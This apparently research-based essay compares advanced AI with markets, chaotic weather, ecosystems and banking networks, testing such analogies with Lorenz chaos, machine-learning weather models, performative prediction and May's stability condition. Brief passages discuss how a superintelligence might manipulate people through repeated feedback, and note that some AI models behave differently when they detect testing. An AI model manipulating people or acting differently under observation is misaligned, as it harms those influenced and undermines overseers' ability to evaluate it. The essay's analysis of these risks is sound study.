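# Markets, Weather and Other Emergent Systems as Comparisons for Advanced AI

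## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

Markets, weather systems, ecosystems and large organisations behave in ways that none of their parts intends. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with such systems, some to warn about advanced AI and some to play down the danger. A recent example is Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay that opens by describing the US stock market in terms that seem to be about a chatbot. In its account, the market runs billions of data points through a huge number of simple, opaque operations and returns answers that are useful and sometimes destructive. People let it make major decisions, while critics worry that it does not share their values and that nobody may be able to control it.

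The description fits both, but it doesn't show whether knowledge of one applies to the other. For instance, economists have some idea why stock markets crash. Whether a chatbot can do anything that deserves to be called a crash depends on whether those causes have a counterpart inside it, and the shared description doesn't show whether they do.

### Terms

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact, and that no part has or aims at. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

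A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. In a positive loop the returning effect strengthens the first change, as in a bank run, where withdrawals frighten other depositors into withdrawing too. In a negative loop it dampens the change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. ("Positive" here does not mean good.)

A complex system, such as the weather, has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to work out by studying each part separately. In a complex adaptive system, such as a market, the parts also change their behaviour in response to what happens to them. Traders, unlike air molecules, can learn from experience, and they tend to drop strategies that lose them money.

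A goal-directed system keeps reaching the same outcome by different routes when something disturbs it. For example, a chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) puts a thermostat at the bottom of the scale and a thermostat that also controls the windows a little higher. A system that would renovate the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is far above both.

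Emergent behaviour does not require a goal. A hurricane flattens towns, but it does not change course to follow the people who have left. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns how goal-directed it is or will become, and comparing it to the weather suggests a very different answer from comparing it to a corporation.

### Three things that "AI" can mean

The AI side of the comparison varies too. It may be a single trained model, such as a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). It may be many AI systems that interact, including AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps. Or it may be a whole society that depends on AI, with people, firms and governments among its parts.

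In everyday speech, "an AI" can mean the stored numbers that make up a model, one running copy of it, or a personality that several models share, as Variengien points out in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* (2026). Variengien is mainly interested in groups of running copies that act together, and proposes comparing them to human organisations.

For markets, the difference is large. Prices emerge from trades between people who want different things. AI agents that trade for different owners share that feature almost by definition, but a single model does not obviously share it, because one training process adjusts all its parts together to improve the same score. Some researchers do treat a single neural network as a complex system, but on other grounds. The Bloomberg passage compares the market with a single model, which is the harder comparison to defend.

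People also draw opposite conclusions from the same material. The Bloomberg passage reads like a warning. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* uses corporations to reassure, on the grounds that they are nonhuman, pursue their missions without any care for human beings, and have done great damage but also a great deal of good.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses the comparison both to reassure and to warn. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he told an audience that superintelligence is already all around them, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things that individuals cannot. He also warned that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, since they then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. The reassurance rests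 partly on a loose use of "superintelligence", which usually means a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A company does not meet that standard by building cars that no single worker could build.

Others use the comparison to argue that AI continues something old. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi group AI with markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a large scale and have no intentions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had already objected to an earlier version of this view in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). Barak argued that people use chatbots as tutors, researchers and programmers, and that a theory of how societies turn masses of data into decisions does not cover those uses.

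### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar system, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. In the form Paul Bartha describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), we observe that the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, and conclude that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Good and bad arguments share this form, and nobody has found an acceptable rule for telling them apart.

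Counting similarities is not a reliable way to test a comparison. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. But there is no fixed list of properties to count, so the result depends on which ones the person making the argument chooses. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but having a moon has no obvious connection to supporting life.

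In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described analogies using two columns of facts, one about the source and one about the target. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect facts within a column, such as a cause and its effect. For an analogy to be acceptable, Hesse required observable similarities between the two systems and causal relations within the source column, and none of the source's essential properties or causes could be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once reasoned about heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

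Bartha finds these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise, and in 1749 predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as well. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction, but his argument was still a good one, and he ended it with "Let the experiment be made." Bartha therefore requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, which may be a cause, a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would prevent it.

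Extra similarity can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate despite being the poorer match. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. The differences between a trader and a unit in a neural network therefore don't by themselves rule out an analogy between markets and AI.

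Even a good analogy supports less than people tend to take from it. It can show that a hypothesis deserves investigation, which is short of confirming it. In the usual probabilistic account, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if

Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K).

Someone who compares AI with markets normally knows the relevant facts about both. Those facts belong to K, so counting them again as E doesn't change the probability. Some philosophers make an exception for experiments on a stand-in system, such as laboratory analogues of black holes, because these produce new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that claim as controversial.

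For comparisons with AI, most of this comes down to four questions:

1. What causes the feature in the source?
2. Is that cause present in the target?
3. Does anything in the target cancel it?
4. Has anyone checked the prediction in the target?

If the stock market is impossible to control, part of the reason is presumably that nobody owns it and traders respond to each new rule by changing what they do. A single AI model has no traders in it, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it. If a model does prove hard to control, the reason is probably different, and studying the market would teach us little about it. The market's problem is much easier to find among thousands of AI agents working for rival firms. Even there, something might cancel it, for example if all the agents were copies of one model that its developer could change overnight. Someone would have to observe such agents to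 find out.

Reassuring arguments need the same treatment. One is that markets have four properties that worry people about AI, yet humanity has lived with markets for centuries. Markets outproduce unorganised people, they have grown exponentially, they are hard to align with what people want, and nobody fully knows how they make even a pencil. This shows that the four properties are not enough by themselves to make a system an existential threat, but not that AI is safe. Markets have so far depended on people as workers and customers, which may be what has kept them tolerable. An AI that could do every job would lack that restraint.

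### Objections to comparing at all

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the central word of these comparisons. If "emergent" means that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of low-level parts, it applies to everything above the level of a quark, so calling a market crash emergent explains almost nothing about it. Yudkowsky accepts "emerges from" when a specific theory follows, as when chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, but he objects when the word replaces the theory. An easy test is to delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether its predictions change.

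*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergence" is informative because it means that the whole has properties its parts lack. *Is Emergence Magic?* recalls an exchange in which a commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the problem is that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism are emergent too. His objection seems too quick, since people do not usually call the absence of superconductivity emergent, and someone who calls life emergent at least means that it needs no designer. *Emergence Spirals*, a reply from 2025, goes further and proposes more quantifiable measures of emergence. The first defence, however, only justifies using the word as a label for a class of systems. Someone who knows only that markets and AI both belong to that class cannot yet predict what either will do.

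In *The System From Nowhere*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the more political objection that describing AI as a force that arises spontaneously leaves out the people who deliberately designed it. This is right about responsibility, because a company chose to train and release the model, but only partly right about behaviour. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but they do not write out what a model will do in each situation, unlike the programmers of a mapping app, who more or less did. A model can therefore surprise the company that made it.

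A comparison can also transfer people's feelings about one thing to another. Enthusiasts have recommended neural networks as decentralised, like democracies, or emergent, like capitalism. A listener who approves of democracy then thinks somewhat better of the network, although nobody has described anything inside it that would produce a good result. The comparison with capitalism will alarm a listener who dislikes capitalism, with equally little justification.

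Another problem is that people can choose which comparison to make. Someone who likens AI to a baby chimpanzee, which is charming but grows up to maul its keeper, could have picked a golden retriever instead. Both animals illustrate possible outcomes, but neither gives a reason to think one is more likely. Critics who make this point accept analogies as a way to explain an idea, but consider them weak evidence unless the speaker collects all the relevant cases, including the good ones, and works out how often things went badly. They would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself. However, future AI systems can't be studied yet, and a forecast that extends current trends is also a comparison, since it uses the recent past as a guide to the future. A reasonable compromise is to put each comparison beside a rival and explain why one fits better.

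*AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, electricity, a nuclear weapon and a blurry JPEG of the web. Maas did not regard the list as complete. Emergent systems appear under more than one heading, and these headings point policymakers to different problems. The label "complex adaptive system" draws attention to unpredictability, critical thresholds and accidents that arise from the system's own complexity. A comparison with markets, bureaucracies and democracies draws attention to bias and to the problem of getting an agent to serve the person it works for.

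It is less clear how much word choice changes policy. Days after President Trump urged the United Nations to speak of "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms distort public understanding. Maas cites a 2011 experiment with a milder result. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, and those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, but most people in both groups favoured law and order.

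Barak is equally suspicious of articles that say AI is nothing new because it is like X and articles that predict Y with certainty because AI is like X. The alternative is a narrower claim, that one aspect of AI is like X, or that certain AI systems are like X when people use them in a certain way. For example, "AI is like the stock market" is too broad to check, but a researcher could use a simulation to test whether AI agents that trade for rival owners can set off a crash that none of them aims at.

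## Weather: what chaos says about the limits of prediction

Weather is the simplest of the systems that people compare with AI, because nothing in it has a goal or learns from experience. Physicists know the equations that govern the air, but nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris six weeks from today. Some writers on AI argue that no intelligence ever could, and that the same limit on prediction would restrict what a superintelligence could do to people.

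### How errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but within two months of simulated weather the two no longer resembled each other. The simulation contained no randomness, so the rounding must have caused the difference.

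Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reproduced the problem with only three equations, a drastic simplification of how a fluid circulates when something heats it from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the strength of the circulation, and y and z describe temperature differences within the fluid. The solutions never settle into a repeating cycle, and two runs that start almost alike end up far apart. In a chaotic system like this one, tiny differences in the starting state grow until long-range prediction fails, even if the forecaster knows the laws exactly.

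Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, contrast this result with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a vast enough intelligence that knew every force and the state of every object could calculate the whole future. Laplace's imaginary intelligence knows the present exactly, so Lorenz did not quite refute him. But nobody measures anything exactly, and in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict the distant future even approximately.

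While an error is small, it grows exponentially on average. If it starts at size δ₀, its size after time t is

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. Suppose the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. Setting δ(T) = Δ, dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because the measurement error δ₀ is inside the logarithm, measuring k times more precisely adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, however precise the measurements already were. For example, if errors double every day, a tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only 3.3 more. Measurements a million times more precise would add about 20 days.

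Pinball shows how severe this can be. Imagine three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, standing L = 5 cm apart, with a ball bouncing between them without friction. Now follow two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because a disk is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, at least d/R apart in angle. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

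(2L/R)d = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows in 12 bounces to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it. Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. With aim a million times more precise, they could predict about twelve, and quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision.

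The horizon formula sets no absolute limit, since a forecaster who could keep improving the measurements could predict as far ahead as they liked. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have one, because errors in small things grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in one cloud spreads to a storm, and from there to weather patterns as wide as a continent. As an invented example, suppose the last stage of this spread takes four days, and each earlier stage takes half as long as the one after it. Then even an infinitely small error ruins the forecast within eight days.

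Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with ICON, a physics-based simulation from Germany. They started it with errors of ten different sizes, from those in current forecasts, which double in about a day, down to a thousandth of that size. Until the errors reached a tenth of their current size, each reduction lengthened the useful forecast by a steady amount. Below that, the gains shrank, and the forecast levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept, but the levelling off is what Lorenz expected. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this levelling off, although most people use it for any sensitivity to small changes.

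The well-known two-week limit on weather prediction began as a rough estimate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early simulation in which errors doubled every five days. In some later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

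### From weather to climate

A forecast's error stops growing once the forecast differs from the real weather about as much as one random July day differs from another. By then the forecast contains no information about the starting state, though the forecaster still knows what July is usually like. In Lorenz's three equations, two runs that start close together soon have different states at any given moment, but over a long time both spend the same fraction of their time in each region of possible states. Those fractions depend on the fixed numbers in the equations (10, 28 and 8/3), not on where the run began.

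Climate is similar. Its averages depend mainly on things like sunlight and the composition of the air, so scientists can predict that more carbon dioxide will make summers hotter without predicting the weather on any given day. Lorenz (1975) stated that, whatever the method, the predictability of the non-periodic part of a time series decays to zero as the forecast reaches further ahead, while the periodic part, such as the seasons, stays highly predictable.

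In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages are hard to forecast, because the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Forecasters call the range between weather and climate, about two to six weeks ahead, the "predictability desert". Daily detail is no longer predictable at this range, but some slow patterns are, such as sea temperatures and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that travels eastwards over a month or two. Machine-learning weather models, which learn from records of past weather, have recently made progress here. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts matches the centre's physics-based simulation over weeks two to six, using about 200 times less energy. The model also extends useful forecasts of the oscillation's cloud patterns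 by eight days.

Much of the progress comes from forecasting less detail. The European team scored weekly averages because day-to-day changes obscure the signal. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained their model to forecast only the slowly varying components, and it beat the European physics-based forecasts on several measures in weeks five and six. Forecast skill at this range is still small, though. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports doubling the skill of the European AI system by learning to correct its past forecasts, but describes the original skill as "modest".

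### Have machine-learning models beaten chaos?

Up to ten days ahead, AI weather models outperform leading physics-based simulations on common measures, and they can run up to 100,000 times faster. This makes them the closest thing to an experiment on how much a better predictor can improve forecasts of a chaotic system. In several recent studies, however, they mostly failed to reproduce how errors grow.

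Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting errors a thousand times smaller than those in real forecasts. In the physics-based model ICON, such errors grow explosively around rain and thunderstorms. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth, as if better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. Others showed fast growth, but it came from the computer's numerical noise. In two of them, it disappeared when the researchers ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models that produce a spread of possible forecasts. Errors moved from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid initial growth well.

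Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without learning how errors in clouds grow. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With the 24-hour network, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, error growth was much closer to that in ICON, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

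Part of that fall could come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But the same trade-off appeared in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the fast growth of errors, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks given only the slow variables at longer intervals. Shortening the time step without including the fast variables mostly did not have this effect. So a forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring the chaotic details.

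Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, and that the atmosphere may be predictable for a month. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from 732 starting points in 2020. After each run they compared the forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

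The method uses the weather that came later to find the right starting state, so nobody can use it for a real forecast yet. Some of the adjustment also compensates for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based simulations more on this question, which seems reasonable given how inconsistently the AI models respond to small errors. Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, the limit would move only from about two weeks to about a month, far short of the unlimited prediction Laplace imagined.

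### A ceiling on any intelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this to AI. It considers where a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, but still bound by physics, would have little room to outdo people. One case is a task as easy as noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly. The other is a task so hard that nothing can do it well, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead. More thinking does not improve such a prediction, because the measurements do not contain the information the forecaster needs.

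The argument works well against one kind of story, which AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) retells. In it, an AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Such a chain would include a chaotic step somewhere, and the AI could not predict what came after it. But AI Impacts acknowledges that few people who worry about AI rely on this story.

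Chaos in the brain might also limit how well an AI could manipulate people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and prediction errors typically become large in less than a second. If that chaos affects behaviour, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop acting like the original. A superintelligence could not then simulate a person, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked. It would have to rely on general knowledge of how people tend to react, as human persuaders do. AI Impacts suggested checking how far humans have managed to brainwash each other, but had not done so.

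The argument that chaos limits prediction is much less secure for brains than for the weather. Neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others, and Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows how much the chaos affects what people do. Some behavior is predictable even if the neurons behind it are chaotic. For example, most people answer the phone when it rings.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had made the related argument that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts offers another explanation, that chief executives may need charisma more than doctors do. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since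 intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

### Planning around chaos

Critics reply that the argument proves too much. If AI could not plan far ahead because plans need predictions and the world is full of chaotic systems, then humans could not either, yet humans have travelled to the Moon. To establish that AI's ceiling is near human ability, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory does not show that. Heninger and Johnson do not quite claim that the ceiling is so low, since they accept that many tasks leave plenty of room to outperform humans.

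A planner can also avoid the chaotic parts of a problem. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to them, instead of calculating its bounces. Someone who cared only about the score could skip the game by opening the machine and changing the counter.

Control can also succeed where long-range prediction fails. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for holding a chaotic system steady with small nudges. It is easiest to see in a simple equation for an insect population:

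xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Here xₙ is the population in year n, as a fraction of the largest possible, and r is the growth rate. At r = 3.9 the population jumps around chaotically. A population at exactly x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, would stay there, but any small deviation roughly doubles each year.

The controller first waits for the population to come close to 0.744, which it eventually does without intervention. Suppose it reaches 0.734, about 0.01 too low. Without a correction, it would be about 0.02 too high the next year. The controller therefore lowers the growth rate for that year from 3.9 to 3.8, and the population lands within 0.002 of the target. The next correction can be smaller. The controller never needs to predict more than one year ahead, and such small corrections work because of the same sensitivity that ruins long forecasts.

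However, the controller can never stop making corrections. AI Impacts says the same of the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day as new errors grow. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt a plan that depends on one remark and a long chain of consequences, but a weak reason to doubt that an AI could influence people if it talks to millions of them every day, sees how they respond and tries again. Such an AI would not need to predict individuals, just as someone who sends out a million scam emails only needs to know that about one person in a thousand will fall for them.

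### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The biggest difference between weather and the other systems is that forecasts do not affect the weather, whereas predicting that a bank will fail can make it fail.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a wheat price of p, the price turns out to be R(p). Farmers who expect a high price plant more wheat, which brings the price down, so R might be

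R(p) = 150 − 0.5p.

Announcing 120 produces a price of 90, so the forecast is wrong, but announcing 100 produces a price of 100. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a self-fulfilling forecast like this exists if prices stay within fixed limits and R is continuous (has no sudden jumps). The forecaster must still know how people will react, which is often the hard part.

If reactions do jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if all drivers trust a traffic app and it predicts that a road will be clear, they all take that road and block it, but if it predicts a jam, they all stay away and the road is clear.

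A forecaster who doesn't know R might use each result as the next forecast. This works for the wheat farmers above, where a first forecast of 120 is followed by 90, 105 and 97.5, closing in on 100. If the farmers react more strongly, so that R(p) = 250 − 1.5p, the correct forecast is still 100, but the same method gives 120, 70, 145 and 32.5, moving further from 100 each time.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the same problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If using a model with settings θ leads to data with distribution D(θ), they call the settings θ* stable when

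θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*),

where ℓ is the model's error on a data point Z. In words, the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε is how strongly the data respond to changes in the model, γ is the least amount by which the error function curves, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle, as with the second group of farmers.

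A stable forecast may still be harmful. If depositors believe whatever they read, publishing either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" can make it true. The forecaster is then partly choosing the outcome, and rewarding an AI forecaster only for accuracy would not favour the better outcome.

Traders look for regularities in prices and trade on the ones they find, which tends to remove them. AI Impacts therefore suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", although it thinks some chaos is probably involved too. Meteorologists can keep using a new regularity in the atmosphere after publishing it, which traders usually can't do with one in prices.

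Some AI models also react to observation, behaving differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. More precise measurements let forecasters predict the weather a few days further ahead, but making tests of such a model more precise may only show how it behaves during tests.

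## Ecosystems and banks: an earlier attempt to make policy by comparison

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, two researchers used ecology to argue for new banking rules. Regulators have since adopted several of those rules, and economists have tested parts of the reasoning on real banks. This comparison therefore has a track record, which most comparisons with AI still lack.

Andrew Haldane was a senior official at the Bank of England, and Robert May was a physicist who had turned to ecology. According to May's account in the New Economics Foundation's *Financial System Resilience Index*, he met Haldane through Mervyn King, whom May knew from serving as the British government's chief scientific adviser. Their 2011 paper, *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, started from a result May had published in 1972.

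### May's stability condition

In the 1960s many ecologists believed that complexity keeps ecosystems steady. Evelyn Hutchinson, for example, suggested that Arctic communities may be too simple to damp the wide swings in their animal populations.

May examined the idea with a mathematical model of S species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance if it lived alone. He connected the species at random, so that any two interact with probability C and each effect is as likely to be helpful as harmful. The typical strength of an effect, relative to how fast a species recovers alone, is σ.

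For small disturbances x, the whole system follows

dx/dt = Ax,

where A is a table (a matrix) of the effects that the species have on themselves and each other. The eigenvalues of A are numbers that show how fast each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks, and the system recovers only if they all have negative real parts. Without interactions, every eigenvalue would be −1. Random interactions spread the eigenvalues over a disc around −1 with radius σ√(SC). A large system is therefore stable only if the disc does not reach zero:

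σ√(SC) < 1.

When C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, an ecosystem with 100 species is stable, because the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. With 150 species, the left side is 0.3 × √15, or 1.16, and the ecosystem is unstable, even though each species would still recover alone. The limit is about 111 species.

The arrangement of the links matters too. In one of May's examples, systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% were stable.

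Real ecosystems do not follow the formula. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of possible links present or the strength of interactions. Real food webs contain many weak interactions and few strong ones, and a predator's effect on its prey is related to the prey's effect on the predator. When the researchers replaced the real interaction strengths with ones drawn from a bell curve, more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted. The webs were fairly small, with 6 to 54 groups of species each.

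Ecologists disagree about how weak interactions affect stability. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* reports a proof that predator-prey networks are less likely to be stable when a large majority of their interactions are weak. May's formula is still a useful baseline because it describes what would happen if ecosystems were assembled at random. The 2023 review *Stability of Ecological Systems* credits the formula with directing attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable.

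### How bank failures spread

Haldane and May saw the same problem in banking. Regulators had checked whether each bank was safe by itself and mostly ignored the links between banks. Those links had multiplied. Claims within the financial system accounted for perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades.

In their simplified network, every bank is the same size, borrows from the same number of other banks and holds the same amount of capital (assets minus debts). As an invented example, suppose each bank has capital of 3 and assets of 100, with 20 in loans to other banks and 80 in outside assets such as mortgages. If one bank loses a tenth of its outside assets, or 8, it uses up its capital and its lenders lose 5 in total, assuming it repays ordinary depositors first. A single lender would lose more than its capital of 3 and fail too, while two lenders splitting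 the loss would lose 2.5 each and survive.

So in this network, links usually make it harder for failures to spread, which is the opposite of what May's formula suggests. But if the first bank loses 16, the shortfall is 13. Two lenders would lose 6.5 each and four would lose 3.25 each. All of them fail in either case, so the better-connected bank brings down more of the others.

Haldane and May thought a second route was almost certainly more important. A failing bank sells assets quickly, their price falls, and every other bank that holds the same assets loses money. These losses grow as more banks fail, unlike loan losses, which shrink as more lenders share them. In a third route, frightened banks stop lending to each other, which forces their borrowers to stop lending too. Many people considered this the most important part of the recent crisis.

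The paper also explains why banks that each play safe can endanger the system. Suppose there are N banks and N kinds of asset, and each asset has a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, the chance that they all fail is ε^N. If every bank spreads its money equally over all the assets, the chance that any one of them fails is

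N^N ε^N / N!

But the banks are now identical, so this is also the chance that they all fail. With five banks and ε = 1%, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380 million. It also raises the risk of all five failing by a factor of 26, from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 380 million.

Taken literally, these numbers are a good argument for diversifying, because it makes bank failures of any kind far rarer. But the example assumes that the five assets never fall for a shared reason. In a real crisis they often do, and hurried sales push their prices down further. Haldane and May report that more realistic versions of the example still show a higher risk to the system.

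They drew several proposals from this. Regulators should set capital requirements to protect the whole system, and demand the most from banks whose failure would do the most damage. They compared this to epidemics, where it helps to concentrate prevention on "super-spreaders". Capital requirements should rise in booms and fall in recessions. Banks should trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) through a central clearing house, provided that it is extremely robust. Regulators should encourage banks to differ from each other. The system should be modular, with barriers that stop a failure in one part from reaching the rest, much like May's separate groups of species.

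### Johnson's objection and Lux's defence

*Nature* printed two responses in the same issue. The physicist Neil Johnson, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, compared the network to a paper plane, which can illustrate how real planes fly, although nobody would board one scaled up to the size of a 747. He warned that in simulations of complex systems, tiny changes in the assumptions can turn a stable system into an unstable one. He added that links between traders can change at the click of a mouse, unlike those in standard simulations of food webs. He wanted policy proposals to come with a "quantified health warning", based on rigorous statistical tests against up-to-date financial data.

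The economist Thomas Lux replied that very different systems can behave similarly when their parts are connected in similar ways, and that nobody was equating banks with predators and prey. Economists had neglected these connections by studying each bank or investor separately. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 nearly brought down the entire financial system, and standard banking research did little to explain why. Lux still agreed that researchers had to go beyond analogies by mapping the real links between banks and studying how banks choose them.

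Later work has supported Johnson's warning about reversals, starting with May's own result. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, studied competing species using the equation

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ^α − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ^β xⱼ^γ.

The first term is the growth of species i, and the sum is the harm that competition does to it. If α and β are both 1, adding species eventually makes the system unstable, as May found, but if β is raised to 1.5, adding species makes it more stable. To apply May's result to banks, someone would therefore have to know how the effects of one bank on another grow with size, and they could not learn this from the comparison with ecosystems.

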